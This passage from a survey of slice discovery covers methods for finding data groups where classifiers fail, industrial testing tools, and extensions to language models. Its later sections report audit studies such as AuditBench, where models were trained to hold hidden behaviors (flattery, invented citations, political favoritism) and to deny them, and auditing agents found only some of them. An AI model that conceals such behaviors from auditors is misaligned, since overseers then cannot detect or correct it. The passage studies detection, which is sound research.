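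XRM also chooses its own settings by picking the networks that replaced the most labels, on the assumption that many confident mistakes are a sign of reliance on a shortcut.

### Results on the benchmarks

The table shows worst-group accuracy with ordinary training, with the method's inferred groups and with group DRO on the true groups.

| Dataset | Method | Ordinary training | Inferred groups | True groups | Group labels used for tuning |
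|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | GEORGE | 63.3% | 76.2% | about 91% | No |
| Waterbirds | EIIL | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% | Indirectly |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | Yes |
| Waterbirds | XRM | 66.4% | 88.1% | 86.5% | No |
| CelebA | GEORGE | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% | No |
| CelebA | JTT | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | Yes |
| CelebA | XRM | 54.3% | 89.1% | 88.3% | No |
| CivilComments | EIIL | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% | Yes |
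| CivilComments | JTT | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | Yes |
| CivilComments | XRM | 67.2% | 72.2% | 73.8% | No |

The "about 91%" is inferred from the average improvement that Sohoni and colleagues report across their datasets. EIIL was tuned indirectly on Waterbirds because it reused settings that earlier researchers had found. Each team tested its own method, and ordinary training scored from 60.3% to 72.6% on Waterbirds, so the rows are not directly comparable.

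Inferred groups helped in every row, and in most rows they closed about two thirds or more of the gap between ordinary training and training with true groups. GEORGE closed only about half of the gap on Waterbirds and a quarter on CelebA. But it reached 87.3% on CelebA, close to the 89.3% for true groups, when Sohoni and colleagues gave it BiT embeddings instead of the classifier's own features.

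Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on seven datasets and report that its groups beat human group labels on average, 78.1% to 70.1%. All of that lead comes from ColorMNIST, a dataset of colored digits, where the human labels gave 10.1% and XRM gave 69.7%. Those human labels record only which environment a digit came from. Color matches the digit's class for most digits in both environments, so balancing the environments does little to stop a model from relying on color. On the other six datasets, human labels averaged 80.1% and XRM 79.5%.

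### Tuning without knowing the groups

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation set to choose its settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, where it was lower than that of ordinary training. Other methods that train without group labels dropped in the same way. The lower scores are the relevant ones for anyone who does not already know which groups matter.

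One reply is that a few labels can be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on only 119 labeled images, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labeling 119 images takes little work, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone still has to know that the background is the attribute to label, which is what slice discovery is supposed to reveal.

The objection applies less to GEORGE and XRM, because they tune on the groups they infer. GEORGE's tuning depended on the validation data, however. Sohoni and colleagues normally weighted the Waterbirds validation images so that rare groups were as rare as in training, and GEORGE reached 76.2%. Without this weighting, birds on unusual backgrounds counted for more, and GEORGE reached 83.3%, close to the 83.8% it reached when they selected the model with true group labels. Label-free tuning thus works better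 when the validation data contain many examples from the failing group, but nobody can ensure this for a failure they don't know about.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

An alternative to group DRO is to balance the data, either by drawing equally often from each group or by discarding examples until all groups are the same size. In XRM's comparison, these methods reached 87.3% and 87.1% on Waterbirds with true group labels, slightly above group DRO's 86.5%. On CelebA they reached 82.6% and 83.9%, against group DRO's 88.3%. So if the true groups are known, balancing gets most of the benefit. It was less effective with XRM's inferred groups, reaching 82.0% and 77.7% on Waterbirds, where group DRO reached 88.1%.

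Another option is to balance the classes, which needs no group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which this improved performance on the weakest groups. The benefit depends on the dataset. Using the two classes as the groups for group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 54.3% to 68.4%, about 40% of the gain from using XRM's groups, but added less than one point on Waterbirds.

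On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues found that balancing the labels did about as well as group DRO, whereas in XRM's comparison no form of class balancing beat ordinary training. Different tuning of the balanced models may explain the conflict, but either way the modest gains on this dataset are weak evidence that inferred groups help.

Retraining only the last layer takes even less compute. A person labels the groups in a small validation set, then retrains the last layer on a balanced sample of it while the other layers stay fixed. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the labeled examples other methods use for tuning would be enough to reach state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy this way. Nguyen (2022) reports in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that retraining the classification layer on a separate part of the training data consistently performed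 well compared with both group DRO and JTT. Ghosh and colleagues adapted JTT and last-layer retraining to tables of bank and census records and found that last-layer retraining gave better overall predictions, though they did not focus on the worst group.

These results weaken the case for JTT, which uses group labels for tuning, more than the case for GEORGE and XRM, which need no group labels.

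Broad comparisons of methods have also been less favorable than the original papers. Creager and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz across a range of image tasks. When all methods were tuned equally carefully, none of those designed to learn features that hold across environments consistently beat ordinary training. The methods had true environment labels but were tested on new environments, which is harder than improving on a rare group from the training data.

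### How retraining can do harm

Improving accuracy on the worst group usually lowers it on other inputs. On CelebA, JTT lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. In 100,000 new photographs with the same mix as the training data, about 850 would show blond men. JTT would classify at least 290 more of these correctly than ordinary training would, but it would make about 7,600 more mistakes in total. Group DRO with true group labels would make about 2,700 more mistakes than ordinary training. Accepting the extra mistakes may be worthwhile when detecting a rare and dangerous disease but probably isn't for hair color.

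Too much emphasis on small groups can lower worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, Sagawa and colleagues sampled the true groups equally often and got a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, discarding data until the groups XRM inferred were the same size gave 44.6%, against 67.2% for ordinary training.

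Another danger is that these methods treat mislabeled examples as hard ones, because a good classifier will disagree with their labels. Pezeshki and colleagues note that other researchers find wrong labels using almost the same signal as XRM, which is confident mistakes on examples a network has not trained on. JTT would repeat mislabeled examples many times in its second stage. If a slice fails because of its labels, which is one of the three usual causes, retraining on it may reinforce the mistake.

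A method can also push the classifier away from the feature it should use. Since inputs and labels alone cannot identify the spurious feature, EIIL must assume that the first classifier relies on it. Creager and colleagues tested this assumption on the colored digits by varying the share of wrong labels. With a quarter of the labels wrong, shape matched the label in only 75% of the training images, while color matched it in 85%. The first classifier learned color, and EIIL then trained the next one to ignore color. That classifier reached 68.4% accuracy on test data, compared with 13.8% for ordinary training. With fewer than 10% of the labels wrong, shape was the better predictor, so the first classifier learned shape and did well, and EIIL made the result worse.

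Reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut may also increase its reliance on another. For example, photographs of water birds might tend to show water and also to carry a certain agency's watermark. Retraining on groups based on the background leaves the watermark as predictive as before, so a classifier that can no longer depend on the background is more likely to rely on the watermark. The standard benchmarks would not detect this, because their groups record only one spurious attribute.

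### Gains from groups that nobody could name

A retraining gain shows that the inferred groups contain a higher proportion of failing examples than the data as a whole, but not that a person would find the groups meaningful. Flipping the predictions on flagged examples, as Edisa's developers did, has the same limit, since it tests only whether those examples are mistakes.

About half of JTT's list of mistakes on Waterbirds consists of water birds on water, where the background is a reliable guide. They are on the list because water birds of any kind are rare in the training data. A person looking through the list would probably conclude that the classifier has trouble with water birds in general. Yet these images are useful for training. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. On MultiNLI, only 2.2% of JTT's list came from the worst group, but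 worst-group accuracy still rose from 67.9% to 72.6%.

The particular mistakes on the list hardly matter either. Liu and colleagues replaced every image on the Waterbirds list with a random image from the same true group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The list helped because its mix of groups shifted the training data toward the rare ones. So a list can improve a classifier even if it contains few of the errors a person would need to see to understand the failure.

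Purer groups can still help. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose sharply when BiT embeddings gave it a much purer cluster of blond men. But JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on the same dataset after tuning with group labels, even though only 9.4% of its list came from blond men. Worst-group accuracy is thus a poor way to compare how coherent two methods' groups are.

Retraining can also fail to improve a meaningful group. GEORGE found the benign skin lesions that doctors had biopsied, a group any dermatologist would recognize. The classifier's AUROC on them was 0.875 after ordinary training, 0.876 after retraining on GEORGE's clusters and 0.875 after retraining with the true subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that have too few examples from those that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Reweighting helps only when examples are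 too few, and these lesions may be inherently hard, since doctors could not diagnose them by eye either.

Testing whether a group's description is useful requires acting on it. Yu and colleagues did this with the slices found by their method, MCSD. On CelebA, one slice appeared to show blond men, so they added all the validation images labeled as blond men to the training data. For a second slice, women in vintage styles, no labels existed, so they added the slice's own images. On chest X-rays, they added frontal views of ill patients and side views of healthy ones. For comparison, they added the same number of random validation images instead.

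| Added images | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Random | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Matching the slices | 59.8% | 70.1% |

The matching images helped far more than the random ones, and average accuracy did not fall. This is better evidence for the descriptions than a gain from inferred groups would be, because people chose most of the new images by attribute, whether or not the classifier had got them wrong. But the team made the two sets of added images equal only in size, so the share of blond or ill people may have differed, and some of the gain could come from a better balance between the classes. Adding random blond people, or random ill patients, would have shown how much the descriptions contributed.

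## Slice discovery in industrial tools

Several companies have built parts of this research into software for testing models. Most of their tools measure performance on slices the user defines, and some also search the columns of a table for groups on which the model performs poorly. Few cluster embeddings, the method most research on images relies on. Documentation and launch posts are good evidence that a feature exists, but they rarely show that people use it or that it has found a failure nobody suspected.

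### Slices that the user names

TensorFlow (2018) introduced Google's evaluation tool, TensorFlow Model Analysis, with the example of a model that predicts how generously taxi passengers tip. A user can slice the results by hour to see whether the model works as well at night as during the day. Listing the feature "country" produces one slice per country. Listing both "country" and "city" produces a slice for every combination of the two, which TensorFlow warns may take a lot of computation. The tool can also compare a new version of a model with the current one.

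The user must think of the slices and have the data to define them. The guide to TensorFlow's *fairness indicators*, a related toolkit, instructs users to check that their evaluation data have labels for the features they want to slice by. Users without these labels can look for another dataset or try a proxy, a feature that roughly tracks the missing one. As with SemSlicer's rough slices, a poor proxy will tend to understate the gap.

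Other commercial tools work similarly. Google Cloud lets users define slices by a single value, a range of values or every value of a feature. In DataRobot, a user might compare patients who stayed in hospital for a week or more with those who stayed a day or two, then add filters. Galileo's *Dataset Slices* describes saving the results of a keyword search, such as all reviews containing "star wars", as a slice that stays available across training runs.

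Snorkel AI, which sells software for labeling data, offers slicing functions like those that engineers write in *Slice-based Learning*. The example in Snorkel AI's *Using data slices* collects questions about disputes by searching for "appeal", "appealed", "dispute", "disputed" and "disputes". It would miss a question that mentions only "appeals". Users can correct such gaps by adding or removing examples by hand.

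*Slice-based Learning* also used the slices to train the network, but according to the documentation, slices "cannot be directly used for model training." On its website, Snorkel AI presents Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, as published research, not as a feature of its software.

Voxel51, which makes the FiftyOne software for managing image data, also relies on the user to define slices. Its *Preventing Your Vision AI Models From Failing in the Real World* describes a feature that compares performance across conditions such as weather or object size. Comparing across weather requires a weather label for every image. The code example in Voxel51's *Evaluating Models* assigns the labels "sunny", "cloudy" and "rainy" at random, so any difference in performance between them is due to chance.

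### Searching the columns

Microsoft's Error Analysis tool looks for groups that the user has not named. It fits a decision tree that uses the input features to separate a model's errors from its correct answers, according to Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*. The tool shows the size, error rate and error coverage of each node in the tree. It also draws a heat map of error rates over one or two features that the user picks.

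The tool grew out of research at Microsoft, including work by some of the people who developed Barlow, which fits a similar tree to visual features. *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Nushi, 2021) demonstrated it on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's error rate was 23.65% overall but 96.77% for married people with more than 12 years of education and capital gains above $4,401.

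This finding is less dramatic than it looks, because the model had only three small decision trees. About 24% of the people in these records earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a lower income for everyone would have nearly the same overall error rate. The group the tool found probably consists almost entirely of high earners. A confusion matrix would have shown that the model misses high earners, although the tool's tree also shows which ones.

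Deepchecks, an open-source testing library, fits many small trees instead of one. According to Deepchecks' *Weak Segments Performance*, the check works as follows:

1. Calculate the model's loss on each row.
2. Select the features that matter most to the model.
3. For pairs of these features, train a small tree to predict the loss.
4. Treat each leaf of each tree as a segment, measure the model's performance on it and report the weakest segments.

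In the example, which uses loans from the company LendingClub, the three weakest segments were:

| Segment | Share of loans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate above 16.3% | 32.7% | 62.9% |
| No mortgage account, loan above $9,625 | 24.9% | 65.7% |
| At most one mortgage account, installment above $326.72 | 33.1% | 66.1% |

These segments are large and easy to describe. Lenders tend to charge high rates when they doubt that a borrower will repay, so the first segment may simply contain loans whose outcomes are hard to predict.

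Choosing features by their importance to the model makes the search faster, but it can leave out the feature that explains a failure. A model may do badly on a group because it doesn't use the feature that sets the group apart. That feature would have low importance, so the default search would tend to skip it. Users can avoid this by choosing the features themselves.

Deepchecks can also turn the search into a pass-or-fail test of whether performance on the weakest segment is above a threshold. Because of the selection effect described earlier, a sound model could fail this test by chance.

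SelfExplainML's *WeakSpot*, part of a toolkit for tabular models, likewise searches one or two features at a time. It can do this with a tree at most three levels deep.

#### Giskard and false alarms

Giskard, another open-source library, also searches with trees by default. Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors* describes a scan that reports a slice if its performance differs from the overall result by more than a threshold (0.05 by default). An experimental option, off by default, instead requires statistical significance and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices.

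mattbit (2023), in *More rigorous evaluation of significance of performance metrics*, a discussion among Giskard's developers and users, acknowledged that testing many slices without a correction could produce many false positives. Two weeks later, the same developer reported that Giskard had mostly addressed the problem but had left the correction off, because significance tests are difficult for measures such as balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. In April 2024, a user asked whether anyone had measured how often Giskard's alerts were worth acting on, and suggested checking them on a large separate test set. The discussion ends without reporting such a test.

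One Giskard report, *5 issues detected*, covers a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.929 on about 1,730 texts. Its balanced accuracy is 0.858 on one slice, the 149 texts of 61 to 69 characters. If these figures were ordinary accuracy, the classifier would have made about 21 errors on that slice, where about 11 would be expected. A slice chosen in advance would do this badly by chance about once in 500 times, but a scan that tries hundreds of slices could easily find one that does.

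The report's most serious finding is a balanced accuracy of 0.735 on 201 texts that contain "van". The string might be the vehicle, the Dutch word for "of" or part of a word such as "relevant". The drop could also come from very few mistakes. If there were two classes, and the classifier got 6 of 195 texts wrong in one and 3 of 6 wrong in the other, its balanced accuracy would be 0.735 even though it classified 95.5% of the texts correctly.

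Both slices are defined by simple properties of the text because the search needs columns. A July 2023 comment on Deepchecks' issue tracker calls weak segments "not well defined for NLP" (natural language processing). Deepchecks' *Property Segments Performance* similarly avoids this problem by searching pairs of properties calculated for each text, or columns of metadata.

#### Google's automated search

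Google researchers also developed an automated search, described in *AutoSlicer*, that runs on many computers at once. Unlike SliceFinder and SliceLine, it can use measures such as AUROC that are not simple averages over examples. It can also look for slices on which a new model does worse than the old one. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the data 20 times and recalculating the results.

The experiments used four public datasets, with slices defined by up to three conditions. On data about electricity, an exhaustive search tested 30,000 candidates at the 1% level and reported 317 on which the model was significantly less accurate than overall. If the model had been equally accurate everywhere, the search would still have flagged about 300 candidates. Chance could therefore account for many of the 317, though the comparison is rough, partly because the 317 exclude slices that lie inside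 others on the list.

Despite this work, TensorFlow's setup guide still describes slices that the user specifies.

### Embeddings in products

According to Voxel51's *FiftyOne Brain*, the company's software runs images through a neural network, compresses the resulting embeddings, usually with UMAP, and plots each image as a point on a map. The user draws a line around a cluster to see its images. This resembles the hand-drawn boundaries that Plumb and colleagues suggested.

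In an example with 10,000 driving photographs, one cluster contained images spoiled by a camera fault and another showed raindrops on the windshield. Some images labeled "night" lay among the daytime ones and turned out to be mislabeled. These are useful findings about the data, but the example includes no test of whether any model did worse on the images. Finding the mislabeled images also required existing time-of-day labels.

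Sliceguard, an open-source library from the German company Renumics, comes closer to the methods in the research literature. According to Suwelack's *Finding data slices in unstructured data*, the library clusters the data, ranks the clusters using methods from fairness research, and then looks for rules that describe them. It accepts embeddings as well as ordinary columns.

Suwelack compared Sliceguard with two tabular methods on CIFAR-100, after calculating properties such as darkness and blur for each image. One of them, DataDome's implementation of SliceLine, found that the classifier had trouble with maples, willows and oaks, especially in images with a high darkness score. On inspection, these images showed trees against a bright background, so a person still had to interpret the rule even though it was made of named columns. Sliceguard found problems with the same trees and with mice.

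Suwelack set SliceLine's minimum slice size to five images to find such narrow slices. SliceLine's original minimum, 1% of the data, would have required 600 images, which is as many as CIFAR-100 has of one kind of tree. Lowering the minimum makes narrow slices visible but also lets in more that are due to chance, and the article doesn't test the slices on new images. Suwelack considers CIFAR-100's classes and metadata too simple for a fair comparison of the tools.

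### Evidence of use

Most published examples use public datasets to demonstrate a feature. They show that the software runs and returns plausible groups, but not that a company has used it to find and fix an unknown failure.

There is some evidence that people wanted such tools. Nushi wrote that a Microsoft mixed reality team had spent several years building internal infrastructure for this purpose before the company released it, and that practitioners often have to build their own tools to examine errors, which is tedious. Suwelack says that finding slices relies heavily on a data scientist's experience and manual exploration. Both had a tool to promote, so their accounts are weaker evidence than an independent survey would be.

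The small studies described earlier, such as those of Barlow, Errudite and Divisi, show that practitioners can use such tools, but not how many use them in their normal work.

### Why automated search has mostly stayed with tables

Missing metadata seems to be part of the reason products do less with images and text, but probably not the main one. Suwelack says that automated search is most effective on problems with rich metadata, and Giskard and Deepchecks support this, since both work around the lack of metadata by turning text into columns. But embedding methods need no metadata, and they still haven't become the standard for images.

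Another reason may be that companies want to run the same test on each new version of a model. A slice such as "customers under 30" keeps the same definition from one version to the next. Giskard's *Create data slices* describes saving slices as functions that users can apply to new data, including data from a model in use. A cluster in a classifier's own features is harder to reuse, because retraining changes the features. Embeddings from a separate network such as CLIP avoid this problem, but the clusters still depend on settings the user has to guess.

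Searches over tables can also be unstable. On census records, an exhaustive search with *AutoSlicer* reported 303 significant slices, but a search that examined fewer than half as many candidates reported 374. The paper attributes such differences to random resampling. So instability alone does not explain why products tend to use tables.

The work of checking slices probably explains more. Suwelack says that people must inspect the results by hand even when a method finds the mathematically best slices, and that building tools for this inspection is a bottleneck for many teams. At five minutes per slice, checking 300 slices would take 25 hours. This may be why the tree-based tools use only a few features at a time and highlight the weakest groups.

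Checking a slice takes much less work in a table, where a rule retrieves every matching row, than in an image dataset, where someone has to find the matching examples first. Annotating Apple's benchmark, built by Zhang and colleagues, took about 36 hours per slice. Vision-language models could reduce this work, but they make the labeling mistakes described earlier.

Some makers have turned to language models. Giskard no longer updates its older documentation, which covers scans of tabular, text and image models, and directs readers to its newer features for generative AI. The older documentation already included a scan for language models and a list of known vulnerabilities, such as hallucination, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and the disclosure of private information. Testing for listed vulnerabilities is closer to checking slices that the user names than to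 slice discovery.

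## What the record predicts for language models, and early tests

Language models also make systematic mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who studied slice discovery in a language model, asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is farther north, and it answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers wrongly place the colder city farther north. A developer who had not thought of this pattern would have to discover it, as a radiologist discovered the chest drains.

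The record on classifiers suggests four things to expect from such searches:

| Prediction | Finding it rests on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A search will find only some of the behaviors, and fewer in realistic tests than in constructed ones | PlaneSpot covered 88% of the planted slices in drawn shapes but 48% in photographs | A search that finds nearly all the known failures of ordinary models |
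| Broad, frequent behaviors will surface before narrow, rare ones | Most methods covered fewer narrow slices than broad ones | Rare behaviors found as often as common ones in the same test |
| Searches will merge separate behaviors | Merged groups held at least a third of the images in the slices that each method missed | A model with several known behaviors, each returned separately |
| A neat group will often not be a defect until someone checks it on fresh examples | Only 51% of the students' hypotheses about groups of photographs were correct | Nearly all clear descriptions passing such a check |

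### Where the analogy is weak

Domino and similar methods need a correct label for every example because they define an error as a prediction that disagrees with the label, but a request to draft a condolence letter has no single correct answer. According to *CASPER* (2026), even Edisa, a method built for text, works only on classification datasets and with encoder models, which turn a text into an embedding instead of writing a reply.

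Researchers can get around this by asking only questions with checkable answers, having another language model judge the replies, or comparing a model with an earlier version of itself and looking for differences instead of errors. Each method has a drawback. For example, a judge may share a blind spot with the model it judges, and the search will then miss the failure, just as a search on a classifier does when the test labels repeat the mistakes in the training labels.

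Open-ended replies also make it harder to tell which failures belong together. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, argue that embedding only the questions groups failures by subject and so mixes different kinds of error. Their method has a language model describe each error, then embeds the question and the description together. The description plays the same role as the label and prediction terms in Domino's mixture model.

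Other differences should make the search easier. A fixed test set contains few examples of a rare slice, but anyone who studies a generative model can write as many as they need. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for two image generators, combining 758 objects with 437 attributes, up to two at a time, and generating 25 images for each combination tested. A vision-language model then picked the description that best fitted each image. A combination counted as an error slice if these choices matched the request less than 80% of the time.

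The search found 247,430 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56% of the combinations it tested, and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo. An "error slice" here is not necessarily a group on which the model does clearly worse than usual, because the 80% threshold is absolute and a weak model can fail almost everywhere. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, failed on 84% of the combinations that added one attribute to an object it could draw.

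Some of these slices are probably false alarms. If a generator drew an object correctly 85% of the time, the object would fall below the threshold by chance in about 16% of tests with 25 images. The search also skips every combination that contains a failed one, so a false alarm on "dog" would leave dogs with attributes untested. The counts do not measure how often people ask for these combinations.

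Descriptions have also improved since 2022, though this does not remove the selection effect. Domino had to choose descriptions from a fixed list of phrases, whereas today's language models can write, test and revise their own.

### How much a search finds

The closest equivalent to a planted-slice benchmark for language models is *AuditBench* (2026). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, hallucinating citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behavior in two ways and trained the models in two ways not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An investigating agent, a language model that plans its own questions, talked to each model and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the guesses described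 the behavior.

The basic agent, which could only chat with the model, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest of the four training combinations and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the basic agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

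The best tool's average depends heavily on how the models learned their behavior. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two sets of models that learned from documents describing the behavior. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models that learned from example conversations. A user who does not know how a model learned its behavior cannot tell which figure applies.

This test is lenient because it allows ten guesses. An auditor who always included flattery and deference to users among them would be right for two of the 14 behaviors, or 14% of the models, without asking a single question. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the success rate, like the scores in Domino's benchmark, does not measure false reports. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that models trained narrowly to show one behavior may be easier to audit than models in which a behavior develops more diffusely.

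A second test with known answers had much higher scores. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared a model with a copy told to adopt a persona. They used 36 personas and repeated each test four times. For each of 35 sets of prompts on other subjects, a language model read pairs of replies and wrote one hypothesis about how the two models differed. A second language model then tried to tell new replies apart using the hypothesis.

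In every run, at least one hypothesis that passed this test described the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt sets produced such a hypothesis. But Pope and colleagues chose personas that reliably appear in open-ended writing, and the instruction was present for every reply. The test therefore resembles SpotCheck, in which the classifiers failed on nearly every image in a slice.

Two other studies searched step-by-step records of agents' work. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, borrowed a method from the social sciences. One language model labels what happens in each record, another groups the labels, and a third merges the groups into a running list until new batches add almost nothing. Experts had already read about 500 records from each of three benchmarks and listed the types of failure. GPT-5 judged that the automatic lists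 covered 74% to 91% of the experts' types.

This is the strongest evidence against the prediction of low recall, but it has limits. The experts' lists contain only failures that people noticed, so a rare failure that everyone missed does not lower measured recall. A broad category can also count as covering a specific one. The experts' lists have 15, 11 and 10 entries, and the reported percentages cannot be simple shares of these. For example, 75.0% of 15 is not a whole number. For individual failures, the lists being evaluated matched the experts' explanation in 58% to 88% of cases.

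*TraceDance* (2026) addresses an easier task, finding occurrences of a behavior that someone has already named. The system turns a description of the behavior into executable conditions and searches recorded sessions for moments that meet them. As a check, a language model read some sessions directly. The conditions retrieved all eight of its confirmed cases for one behavior, but 62.7% and 75.6% of those for two others.

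| Test | What the search had to find | Found |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, basic agent | One implanted behavior per model | 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench, best tool | One implanted behavior per model | 58.0% of runs |
| Pope and colleagues | One persona per model | 100% of runs |
| Lu and colleagues | Failure types on an expert list | 74% to 91% |
| *TraceDance* | Cases of a named behavior | 63% to 100% |

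These results support the prediction that recall will be partial, except where a behavior affects almost every reply. The prediction that recall will be lower in realistic tests remains untested. AuditBench and the persona test both used constructed models. The only answer key for ordinary agents is the expert lists, which are incomplete and produced high scores.

### Frequent behaviors and rare ones

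The AuditBench results for individual behaviors mostly fit the prediction that broad behaviors are found first. The basic agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, all of which appear in ordinary replies. It rarely identified the behavior of a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at one AI company and behaved normally with everyone else.

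It had similar trouble with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up. In the easiest of the four training combinations, it identified this behavior in one of 16 runs. At that rate, it would need about 11 runs to have an even chance of finding the behavior, and someone would have to check the 110 guesses from those runs. Three of the additional tools raised the count to 14 or 15 of 16.

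However, frequency alone does not explain the results. The basic agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, even though that behavior appears only when animals come up, but it found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A likely reason is that auditors tend to ask about ethical topics early and seldom make deliberate mistakes over several turns. How often a behavior appears in the conversations an agent chooses to have therefore matters more than how often it appears in ordinary use. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that audits depend on the scenarios an auditor can anticipate.

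Clustering also tends to return common, superficial behaviors. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used clustering to link changes in a model's replies to the training examples that may have caused them, without specifying any behavior beforehand. The groups it highlights concern formatting, verbosity, contaminated training data and examples that favor correct refusals. The contaminated data would interest a developer most. A real change in formatting or length may not be a defect.

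The study of active slice discovery by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that some slices are harder to separate than others of similar interest. In their method, a person labels whether selected examples belong to a slice, and a small detector trains on those labels. They tested it on online comments, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 as the detector's input. A few hundred labels were enough to detect slices based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, with high accuracy. Detection of slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

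Accuracy can mislead here because most comments are outside any given slice, so a detector that always answers "no" can score well. The best accuracy on "disagree" was 85.8%, with 250 labels. If 15% of the comments drew that reaction, always answering "no" would score 85%, and the detector would have learned almost nothing. If half of them did, 85.8% would be a good result.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how common the slices are, so either reading could be right. This also makes the slices hard to compare, since a detector would score high accuracy on a rare identity slice even if it labeled every input as outside the slice. They also do not report whether the language model does worse on any of the slices. The experiment therefore measures how easily a detector can learn a category that people have already defined, and it is weak evidence about the order in which a search would discover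 failures.

The AuditBench results support the prediction overall, but an agent's choice of questions can reveal a narrow behavior or hide a broad one.

### One behavior or several

Nobody seems to have directly tested the prediction about merging. A direct test would need a model with several known behaviors, but each AuditBench model has only one implanted behavior, and each of Pope and colleagues' models has only one persona. Two studies offer indirect evidence.

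Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended ProbeLLM to agents in *ProbeAgent*. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of language model and supporting software and linked failures with similar causes. They note that a chain of links can join failures that have little in common, much as Plumb and colleagues found that clustering joined slices that were separate in the embedding. ProbeAgent therefore splits a group unless its members are, on average, more alike than any member is to an outside failure. This rule raised the agreement between descriptions and a model's judgments from 78.0% to 91.8%, which suggests that the groups formed without it had mixed several errors.

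The rule can also split failures into too many groups. ProbeAgent produced 536 descriptions, about one for every 2.3 failures. Several hundred narrow descriptions of a few recurring mistakes may be little more useful to a developer than one description that is too broad.

Splitting also occurs when a person lists the candidate patterns. Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 160 questions about a packet of linked tables. Half of the questions needed one lookup to reach a renewal code and half needed three. Their procedure, JANUS, confirmed six patterns, and five of them involve the three-lookup questions:

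| Pattern | Questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 80 | 65.0% |
| Three lookups, indirect question | 40 | 72.5% |
| Three lookups, confusingly similar rows | 40 | 62.5% |
| Three lookups, indirect question, similar rows | 20 | 70.0% |
| Three lookups, tables written as running text | 40 | 57.5% |

The numbers of questions are inferred from the error rates. Questions with one lookup had an error rate of 7.5%, so all five rows look bad by comparison. But two of the combinations have a lower error rate than three-lookup questions overall, so they add nothing to the diagnosis. HiBug2 discards a combination that does better than a broader one, so it would have removed both. Repantis and colleagues treat the five as one common pattern.

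The sixth pattern was that the error rate was lower when the needed rows came near the ends of their tables. JANUS did not combine this property with the number of lookups, because that combination was not on its list. SliceLine builds its own combinations, and it found an error rate of 88% on three-lookup questions whose rows came earlier, which implies about 43% on those whose rows came late. If the difference holds on new questions, this is a more precise description of the failure than any that JANUS confirmed.

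### Patterns that fail a fresh check

JANUS tests whether a pattern is real before reporting it, as follows:

1. Fix a list of yes/no properties and divide the questions into two parts.
2. On one part, calculate the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property.
3. Shuffle the yes/no values among the questions to create decoys, and calculate the same difference for each decoy.
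4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false patterns is at most 10%.
5. Report a pattern only if the difference on the other part has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The estimate in step 4 is

(L / K) × D / R

Here L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, D the number of decoys that pass the threshold, and R the number of real properties that pass. The test on tables had ten properties and 200 decoys, so each passing decoy counts as 0.05 of a false pattern. With six real properties passing, up to 12 decoys could pass as well.

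JANUS confirmed no slices on two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which tests reading of long documents. Haiku answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2. SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned a LongBench v2 slice with a 93% error rate.

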